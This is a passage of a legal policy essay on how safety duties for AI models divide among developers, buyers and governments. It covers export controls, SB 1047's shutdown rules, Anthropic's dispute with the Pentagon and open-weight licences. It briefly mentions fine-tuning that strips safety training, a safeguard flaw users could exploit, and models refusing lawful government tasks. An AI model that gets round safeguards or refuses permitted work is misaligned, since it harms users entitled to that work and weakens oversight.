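The government once had a more specific rule for models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips but also created ECCN 4E091, a new code for the weights of certain advanced models. Sending those weights to any foreign country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that a foreign firm had trained abroad in a facility built around American chips.

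This rule controlled the model itself, so it applied even if the exporter knew nothing about the recipient's plans. It covered only closed models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called "closed-weight dual-use AI models" in its summary of the rule. Dual-use models have both civilian and military uses.

The rule never took practical effect for weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). But the announcement did not change the regulations. A year later, they still contained a worldwide licence requirement for weights, which BIS could have begun enforcing without writing a new rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability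 Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress.

BIS removed the code in an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also removed the related rule on foreign-trained weights.

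Some controls on weights remain. Weights are probably still "technology" under the EAR, so rules about forbidden uses and users can apply to them, and BIS can still impose licence requirements by letter. A separate January 2026 rule allows certain chip exports to China if, among other conditions, cloud companies promise not to transfer weights trained on those chips. But there is no longer a general requirement to apply for a licence simply because a closed model is powerful, so for most sales abroad the seller is back to asking about the buyer.

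### Chips that change their use after delivery

The same November rule adds detailed duties for chips in a new section 744.24. The section covers Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced American chips but can rent time on them in a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop firms getting around the existing limits on shipments.

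A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for an AI data centre. Sites that share work as a single system count together towards the threshold.

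The use can also change after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys chips to serve European hospitals and two years later rents most of them to a Chinese AI company. BIS treats the change as a transfer (in-country) even though no chip has moved, and the data centre must get a licence first. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the duty falls on anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even if they had no part in importing it. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

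According to the National Law Review (2026), the new rule gives the supplier its own duties at the time of sale. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the buyer that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's permission. It must also keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag to resolve. On WilmerHale's stricter reading, the rule presumes in that case that the supplier knows of a violation.

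Under this arrangement the seller must investigate and warn, and the holder must seek permission if the use changes. Nobody has to predict how a customer will use the chip over its whole life. The warning also makes it hard for a data centre to claim that it did not know the rule.

The rule's legal basis has a weakness similar to the June letter's. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule without a new statute. But the chips are clearly subject to export control, so BIS has a stronger legal case here than it had for controlling access to a model.

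### When a seller can know the use

These duties work best when a seller has few customers and can find out who they are. A data centre operator that rents hundreds of chips to one company has a contract with that company and can ask who owns it. Similarly, Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, so officials could approve particular organisations within two weeks.

Anthropic could not sort Fable 5's users even by nationality, which is much easier to establish than what someone plans to do. Knowing who the users were would not have been enough anyway, because an engineer who has to fix a piece of code and someone who wants to break in may ask for its flaws in the same words. Anthropic's new classifier, which helped bring Fable 5 back, screens the requests themselves and does not depend on knowing who sent them. It blocks some harmless requests to be safe.

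The government's concern didn't fit an end-use rule well either, because it was about a flaw in the safeguards that any user might exploit, and the letter did not say which military intelligence uses the models made possible. In effect, the letter was a product recall. It worked quickly because all the weights were on computers that Anthropic could control. If Anthropic had sold copies abroad, the government could have forbidden further transfers, but the copies already sold would have kept running.

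Resale makes it harder for a seller to know how a model will be used. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the June directive, points out that officials track exported goods through physical inventories and serial numbers. Chips can be counted this way, but a buyer can copy a model's weights overnight and pass them on with no change to any physical inventory. US export law may also bind the second buyer, but the first seller will probably never learn of the transfer.

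Contracts help only a little. Solicitors Journal (2026) criticises standard AI terms in which the customer promises to obey export law, since the customer often depends on the provider to make compliance possible. It suggests that the provider should find out whether its product needs a licence and obtain it, and that the customer should keep to the licence's conditions. This division is sensible when both firms want to comply, but it does nothing about a customer who lies.

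Public release removes the duty to investigate recipients, because the EAR do not cover software that its owner has made widely available, and the 2025 control on weights left out open models. A developer with three foreign customers may therefore have to investigate all three, while one that posts its weights online for anyone, including forbidden users, may not have to investigate anyone. Similarly, US attempts to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because the software was soon freely available around the world. The *Solicitors Journal* article notes that the largest models, unlike encryption, still need expensive hardware, but well-funded states can afford it and are among the users the rules are meant to stop.

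### The example sale under export law

If Firm A, Firm B and Firm B's staff are all American, none of the three deals is an export. The export rules also do not cover a customer in the United States who then uses the model to plan an attack on a power grid. Export law would not require either firm to test or repair the model.

Suppose instead that Firm B is in Norway. Before an outright sale, Firm A must look into any red flags and get a licence if it knows that Firm B will pass the model to a forbidden user. If BIS had enforced the 2025 control, the model's size would also have mattered, because its 2×10^26 training operations exceed the threshold of 10^26. Now Firm A can sell without a licence if it has no reason for suspicion and BIS has sent no letter. After the sale, Firm B must get any licence needed to send the weights to another country. If a dangerous ability is then discovered,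 a letter to Firm A would achieve nothing, because Firm A has no copy left.

When Firm A licenses a copy of its model to Firm B, BIS can write to both firms. It can restrict what Firm A does with its own copy and require Firm B to seek permission before passing on its copy. It can't use this rule to make Firm A repair Firm B's copy, or to make Firm B stop using the model for a purpose that is still allowed.

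If Firm A sells only access, its duties depend on whether it exports anything when Firm B's customers use the model, which is unsettled. BIS's older view is that it does not. Under the view in the June letter, Firm A needs a licence as soon as BIS says so, and it can comply within hours by switching off the service.

In the variant, Firm B trains its copy further. Selling the model does not bring Firm A under the new chip rule, because Firm A supplies no chips. But suppose Firm B has a Chinese parent company and rents the computing power in Norway. Chips exactly at the rule's threshold, running without pause on 16-bit numbers, would need about 20 months for 4×10^25 operations. Firm B would surely want to finish sooner, so it would rent more chips, and the data centre would need a licence. The duty would then fall on a company that neither trained nor sold the model and might know nothing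 about what it can do.

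## California's SB 1047: a shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls

Export law can stop a transfer, but it does not require either firm to test a model or keep a way to shut it down. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required both. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. The bill is still a useful design to study because its drafters had to decide which duties the firm that trained a model should keep once other people had copies. They identified the responsible firm by its function and limited some of its duties to the copies it controlled.

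### Who counted as a developer

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a developer as a person that performs the initial training of a "covered model". Until 2027, there were two ways to do this:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million;
- fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

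Cost here means the price of the computing power at average cloud rates. From 2027, a state agency was to set new compute thresholds, but the cost thresholds would change only with inflation.

A firm that crossed the fine-tuning threshold became a developer, with all of a developer's duties for the modified model. A copy fine-tuned below the threshold was generally a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept some duties for it. Derivatives also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software or changed without fine-tuning.

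The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, this means a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The June version had no such condition. The gap matters because cheap fine-tuning can be dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and other studies in which researchers undid a model's safety training at low cost. A court might have read the definition more sensibly, but the question never reached one.

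### Which duties covered which copies

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer's main duties applied to different sets of copies of the model.

| Developer's duty | Copies covered |
|---|---|
| Test for critical harm before use or release | The model, with a testing procedure that also considers derivatives |
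| Take reasonable care to add safeguards | The model and all derivatives |
| Protect against theft and unsafe modification | The model and the derivatives the developer controls |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | The model and the derivatives the developer controls |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Only the model and derivatives the developer controls |

A "full shutdown" meant stopping any training of the covered model, and stopping the operation of the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. The developer had to build the ability to do this before training began and describe when it would use it. It also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

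Suppose a developer releases a model's weights and a hospital connects a copy to its patient records. SB 1047 would have required the developer, before the release, to consider what people might do by adding tools to the model or removing its safeguards. It would have barred the release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm. Once the hospital had its copy, the developer would not have had to guard that copy, report incidents involving it or be able to switch it off.

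This arrangement puts most of the responsibility for outside copies before release, because the developer can still withhold the model then but can't take the weights back afterwards. But the hospital was not a developer and had no duties under the bill either. If someone stole its copy, nobody had to report the theft, even though the bill counted the theft of a derivative's weights as a safety incident.

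Operators of large computing clusters might also have been able to stop a copy outside the developer's control. The bill would have required them to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This would have applied to a large company using a rented data centre, but not to a hospital running one copy on its own hardware.

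### How the wording changed

Senator Scott Wiener's original version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had a much broader shutdown duty. It covered all copies and derivatives on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person", without saying which person. Read literally, it would have required a developer that had released its weights to have a way to stop a stranger's copy.

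By June, the bill's shutdown duty covered only computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator. It also left out models obtained under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, a description that fits the standard licences for open-weight models. The California Chamber of Commerce found this exception hard to interpret and insufficient. It complained that developers would still have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing models openly.

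The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the amendments that followed. They excluded derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty and let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware instead of the model. The committee wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The final text went slightly further by also excluding covered models the developer did not control.

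These changes answered the objection about kill switches, but only part of the objection about liability. The Chamber wanted the user who intended harm to be liable, which is a version of the intent test. The final bill still required the developer to take reasonable care that derivatives, including those it would never control, did not cause critical harm.

The June amendments also changed who counted as a developer. In February, the term covered anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. The committee replaced this with the person who performs the initial training, to focus on those in a position to comply. The new definition worked well up to the model's release, but it left out a buyer that later acquires the model.

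The committee closed another loophole at the same time. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties but counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could have copied its model to another set of computers and claimed the exemption for the copy.

The threshold for modifiers changed several times. At first, a modified model counted as a derivative however much someone had changed it, and only a model trained entirely independently did not. A later version set the limit at 25% of the original model's training compute. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the original developer would then have had to disclose how much compute it had used so that modifiers could calculate the limit. The committee's fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations made this disclosure unnecessary. The amendments also removed the original developer's duty to set reasonable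 requirements for modifiers.

The committee doubted whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much further training by others. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee estimated this at about 200,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 65 million of the original training data. The leaked figures may be wrong, but even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap. A compute threshold is easy to check, but a modifier can change a model's behaviour while staying far below it.

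In August the drafters added the $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, they also clarified that a modifier acquired duties only if it did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done, so counting earlier work could have made people developers by accident.

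### The case for the bill and the veto

Supporters argued that the duties were modest. They applied only to firms that could spend over $100 million on computing power for one model, and the committee said that the risk assessments largely matched what those firms already claimed to do. Supporters thought a voluntary promise was not enough because companies have a financial reason to avoid oversight. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that the safety of Californians could be at risk without a clear framework.

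The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected that the bill favoured the largest developers. A startup that trained its own covered model would have had all the bill's duties, while one that made small changes to a large company's model would have had none. This could have pushed startups to depend on large companies' models. The objection has some merit, but without a threshold for modifiers, thousands of small firms would have had to test models they had barely changed.

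In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill might give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. These objections were about which models the bill covered, and did not address how to divide duties between a developer and later holders. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, focused on disclosure.

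### Control in practice and control on paper

The bill's definitions don't specify whether "controlled" means legal or factual control. It is unclear whether a licensor with a contractual right to demand deletion of a licensee's copy would also have needed a way to shut that copy down.

There is a good argument for assigning responsibility by factual control. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2023 paper by Cobbe, Veale and Singh about AI supply chains. Each firm in a chain sees little beyond the firms it deals with directly, a limit the 2023 paper calls the "accountability horizon". As a result, neither the firm that produces a model nor the one that deploys it has both the knowledge and the control needed to ensure the whole product follows the rules. Cobbe, Veale and Singh conclude that responsibility should go to whoever has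 factual control, regardless of the contracts. Otherwise a firm could keep making the decisions while a contract named someone else as responsible.

Riegler and colleagues apply this to software that people build around a model. They planted nine weaknesses in a program and asked a small model to find them. With hand-built tools added, the system found all nine. Without the tools, the model caused no confirmed crash at any of them, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. The test used only one artificial target, but it shows how much a model's abilities can depend on what someone adds to it. Riegler and colleagues would give the duty to assess such a system to whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. Under SB 1047, a copy combined with other software remained a derivative of the original model, and combining them did not make a firm a developer.

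A modifier that controls its copy of a model still can't perform every duty if it lacks the original training records. Williams and colleagues add that the original developer can't predict every modification, but they expect that rules for upstream developers will be necessary. They would add duties for a modifier only if it has raised the risk to an unacceptable level or is likely to, and only if regulating it would meaningfully reduce that risk.

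The main weakness of a control-based test is that a firm can end its duties by giving up control. A developer that sells access to a covered model has to secure the model, report its incidents and maintain a shutdown capability. If it finds this too expensive, it can sell the model outright and delete its own copy, which ends the seller's compliance costs without making the model any safer.

SB 1047 limited some ways a developer could avoid responsibility. A developer could not escape the tests and safeguards required before release by promising to give up control later. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone in exchange for using the developer's products. Courts could ignore the separation between affiliated companies if their structure was a deliberate and unreasonable attempt to avoid liability and would frustrate enforcement. But none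 of these rules required a genuine, independent buyer to take over the duty to maintain a shutdown capability. A legislator could close that gap by making the seller keep the duty until a buyer able to perform it had accepted it.

### The example sale under SB 1047

Firm A would count as a developer because it used 2×10^26 operations and spent $250 million, assuming that all the money went on computing power. Before any of the three deals, it would have to test the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If the tests showed an unreasonable risk that the model would help someone cause a critical harm, such as a disastrous attack on a power grid, Firm A could not offer the model commercially. Under the intent-to-discard test, by contrast, it could sell the model despite knowing of the danger.

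After an outright sale, Firm A is still the developer because it trained the model, but it has no copy to secure or shut down. Firm B has the model and could shut it down, but has no duty to maintain that ability because it did not train the model. The February draft would have counted Firm B as a developer because it owned the model, but might have spared it most duties by treating copies as derivatives.

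It is less clear whether Firm A would have to keep filing annual compliance statements. The final bill required them while the covered model remained in commercial use, even if someone else was using it. But an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, and derivatives triggered this duty only if the developer controlled them. The answer therefore depends on whether Firm B's file is the original model or a copy, a distinction that doesn't fit computer files well.

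If Firm A licenses a copy of the model to Firm B, Firm A must secure its own copy and be able to shut it down. It has the same duties for Firm B's copy only if its rights under the licence amount to control. If Firm A sells access instead, it keeps every duty and can shut the model down when Firm B's customer finds the dangerous ability.

In the variant, Firm B fine-tunes its licensed copy with 4×10^25 operations for $50 million, which exceeds both fine-tuning thresholds. Firm B becomes a developer and must have its own safety protocol, security measures and shutdown capability before that training starts. Firm A remains responsible for its original model, but Firm B's version no longer counts as a derivative of it. Under the earlier 25% rule, Firm B would not have had a developer's duties, because its fine-tuning used only 20% as much compute as Firm A's training.

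Firm B could also stay below the final threshold of 3×10^25 operations by training slightly less. Reaching the threshold would cost $37.5 million at Firm A's price per operation. If Firm B stopped at 2.9×10^25 operations, for about $36 million, its version would remain a derivative and Firm B would have no duties as a developer. Firm A would have had to take reasonable care in advance to prevent that version from causing critical harm, even though Firm B alone decided what to train it on.

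## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a buyer that rejects the seller's conditions

SB 1047 would have required little of a developer once a copy of its model was outside the developer's control. A developer can still try to limit the use of such a copy by contract, as Anthropic did when it supplied models to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In early 2026 the Department insisted that Anthropic drop its last two limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to exclude the company from federal and defence work. Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes.

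### What the terms forbade and how the model reached its users

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms, which neither side disputed. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

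In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's.

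Anthropic was often several steps away from the people who used Claude. It supplied the model to the Department or to a main contractor, and the Department used Claude Gov through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Other contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government. The platform partners agreed to the usage policy, so the two limits could bind people further down the chain only if each contract included them.

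Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the policy and no direct view of how the Department used the model. An Anthropic executive put a question about Claude's role in a military operation to a software vendor that supported the Department. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the court copies of press reports that identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company did not object to that use, but officials later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

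### The designation

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop the government from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Lin pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, although the first treated it as a danger. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

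The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal notices dated 3 March followed under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The Department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

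Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had written the memo that justified the designation two days earlier.

### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily suspended the President's directive, Hegseth's directive and the designation under § 3252. She left the Department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The challenge to the § 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined to suspend the designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that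 one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts from managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The test is the supplier's intent, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to stop other agencies from buying Claude or to make every defence contractor stop dealing with Anthropic.

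On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. Section 4713 applies to "any person", and the majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions". But they held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report.

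The majority's reading seems too broad, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. A definition that covers all of them doesn't help officials tell a saboteur from a supplier that openly states its limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

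The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The Department had accepted the same restrictions for two years, so Judge Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding without the government reacting this way. In their view, the Department acted because the company refused a contract term.

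On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

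### Who controlled what

A supplier can control a model through a contract, by training its behaviour, by having the power to cut off access, or by possessing a copy. The two sides often argued about "control" without distinguishing between these. The table shows how each kind of control was divided between them.

| Kind of control | Anthropic | The Department |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Had two prohibitions and wanted to keep them | Wanted to replace them with "all lawful uses" |
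| Model behaviour | Trained each version, but could not change one after delivery | Could test a version and reject it, and wanted assurance that it had no hidden limits |
| Cutting off access | Could not shut down a delivered model, but could decline to supply the next one | Could remove Claude from its systems and keep Anthropic out of its supply chain |
| Possession of a copy | Supplied the models but could not reach the deployed copies | Had models running on its systems, supplied directly or through contractors |

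Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the Department's prompts or alter a model after delivery. Any update requires training a new model to replace the old one, and the Department and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic therefore could not have switched off the models on the Department's systems the way it switched off Fable 5 after the June 2026 export directive.

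The government later backed away from the claim about access after delivery. It still argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before handing it over, whatever the contract allowed. That is a reasonable worry for a military buyer, because even someone who has a copy of a model can find it hard to inspect. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so changing suppliers would not remove the problem.

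A model's training can limit what a customer does with it, even if nobody intends it to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using Anthropic's commercial model, which refused some of the CDC's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make a suitable model available. The refusals came from the model's training rather than the contract, so an "all lawful uses" clause alone would not have stopped them. A buyer that wants a model to perform every lawful task also needs a supplier willing to train it that way, or the ability to retrain it.

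The Department could also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred companies asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stayed in place.

In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, they said that contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers. Under the § 3252 designation, a contractor with a general licence could also use Claude to write software for a national security system, because Anthropic would not formally be a subcontractor. The ban therefore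 depended more on contractual relationships than on how much Claude influenced military software.

### Elected officials and the supplier's knowledge

The Department's best argument is about democratic authority, since voters can remove a president who misuses military technology but cannot remove Amodei. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either of the two prohibitions. If that account is right, officers might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or change important technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

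Amodei wrote that the Department, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He based the two prohibitions on what the company had learned from training and testing Claude, including how the model fails. The Department ran its own tests, but it had not trained the model and presumably knew less about Claude's weaknesses.

This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, a claim about the product that later tests could confirm or refute. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly technical too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That may well be true, but Congress should set the limits on surveillance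 by statute, rather than leaving a supplier to set them by contract.

The phrase "all lawful uses" has its own weakness, because the model may not be able to perform every lawful use safely. A better contract might let the Department make the final decision on a use but require Anthropic to disclose its test results and known failures first. The Department would then record who approved the use and accept responsibility for monitoring it. This would give officials the authority they wanted while letting them draw on the supplier's knowledge, but it would not satisfy a supplier that objects to a use on principle.

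### Duties that lapse

If a buyer takes control of a model and rejects the seller's conditions, it would be natural for the safety duties to pass to the buyer too. New York's law and the EU's both leave gaps here when the buyer is a government.

New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced models, requires developers to address catastrophic risk but excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of that risk. Suppose the Department lawfully uses a model to direct weapons and the model selects the wrong targets, killing hundreds of people. The developer would not have had to treat this possibility as a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require the Department to assess it either, and a US state generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations.

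The exclusion covers only lawful activity, so harm could still fall within the definition if officials used the model illegally or a spy stole the Department's copy. But a developer with no access to the Department's systems could not detect the illegal use or guard the copy. It could only consider these risks before delivery, much as SB 1047 would have required developers to do for copies outside their control.

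The EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The Act therefore doesn't make a defence ministry take over the duties that a civilian supplier would have had, although national law or the military's own rules may impose others. The Act still applies to any civilian uses of the same system.

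The exclusion covers AI systems, while the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk apply to the models themselves. A developer that sells the same model to hospitals and armies therefore probably keeps its duties for the model, even if a particular military system built on it is exempt. It is less clear whether those duties would apply to a model trained and sold only for military use.

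Anthropic's two prohibitions partly filled this gap, since they covered government uses that such laws may not regulate. They were a weak substitute for a regulatory duty because Anthropic could not see a breach and no public authority could enforce them on behalf of the people at risk. If Anthropic dropped them, no regulator would automatically gain a power to replace them.

A legislator could instead give the duties to the government department that uses the model and appoint an inspector cleared to see secret work. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such a duty would work only if suppliers learned of the incidents. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, so the Pentagon would have to pass on the information or report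 the incidents itself.

### The example sale with an army as the customer

Suppose Firm B is a defence contractor that buys Firm A's model to supply to the US Army, and Firm A wants to forbid its use in autonomous weapons. After an outright sale, Firm A has no copy and can rely only on a promise in the sale contract. The Army is not a party to that contract, so Firm B must put the same limit into its own contract with the Army. If the Army insists on "all lawful uses", Firm B loses either the Army as a customer or the right to supply the model.

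A licensed copy gives Firm A little more control. Firm A can end the licence or refuse to supply a newer model, but the Army's copy will keep running unless the people who hold it switch it off. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Gov. If Firm A sells only access, it can enforce its limit by cutting Firm B off. An army fears being cut off during an operation, so it has good reason to demand a copy. But once it has one, Firm A cannot withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

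In the variant, Firm B's further training could remove some of the refusals that Firm A trained into the model. Firm B would then control the model's behaviour, and on the D.C. Circuit's reading it would be manipulating the model too. The Army might prefer this arrangement if it trusts Firm B more, but the Army would still depend on a supplier's choices about training.

If the Army then uses the model in a lawful operation against an enemy's power grid, New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the resulting harm. The exclusion does not apply if a thief copies the model from the Army and attacks a power grid in New York. Firm A would have had to consider that danger before the sale. Only the Army could have stopped the theft, but New York's law does not require it to protect its copy.

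## Open-weight models: when no one can take the model back

A developer can name an army that holds a copy of its model, but when it publishes a model's weights, strangers download them and nobody has a full list of who did. In June 2026, for example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published the weights of Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 in official tests of hacking ability.

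### The licences and the copies

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence. Anyone may use, change and sell copies of the model as long as they include the copyright notice, and Z.ai accepts no liability. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and notes that Z.ai has not disclosed its specific training data or methods. Z.ai's download page is on Hugging Face, but NVIDIA also offers a copy in its software catalogue (*zai-org GLM-5.2*), so people could still get the model if Z.ai removed its page.

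Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July until it published the weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the files take up 1.56 terabytes and that seven providers were already offering the model that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models.

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 has more conditions. If a company sells access to language models and its revenue, including that of its affiliates, has exceeded $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Very large products built on K3 must display its name. Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally. All users must obey the law, but the licence doesn't require them to keep the safeguards, report accidents or delete their copies at Moonshot's request.

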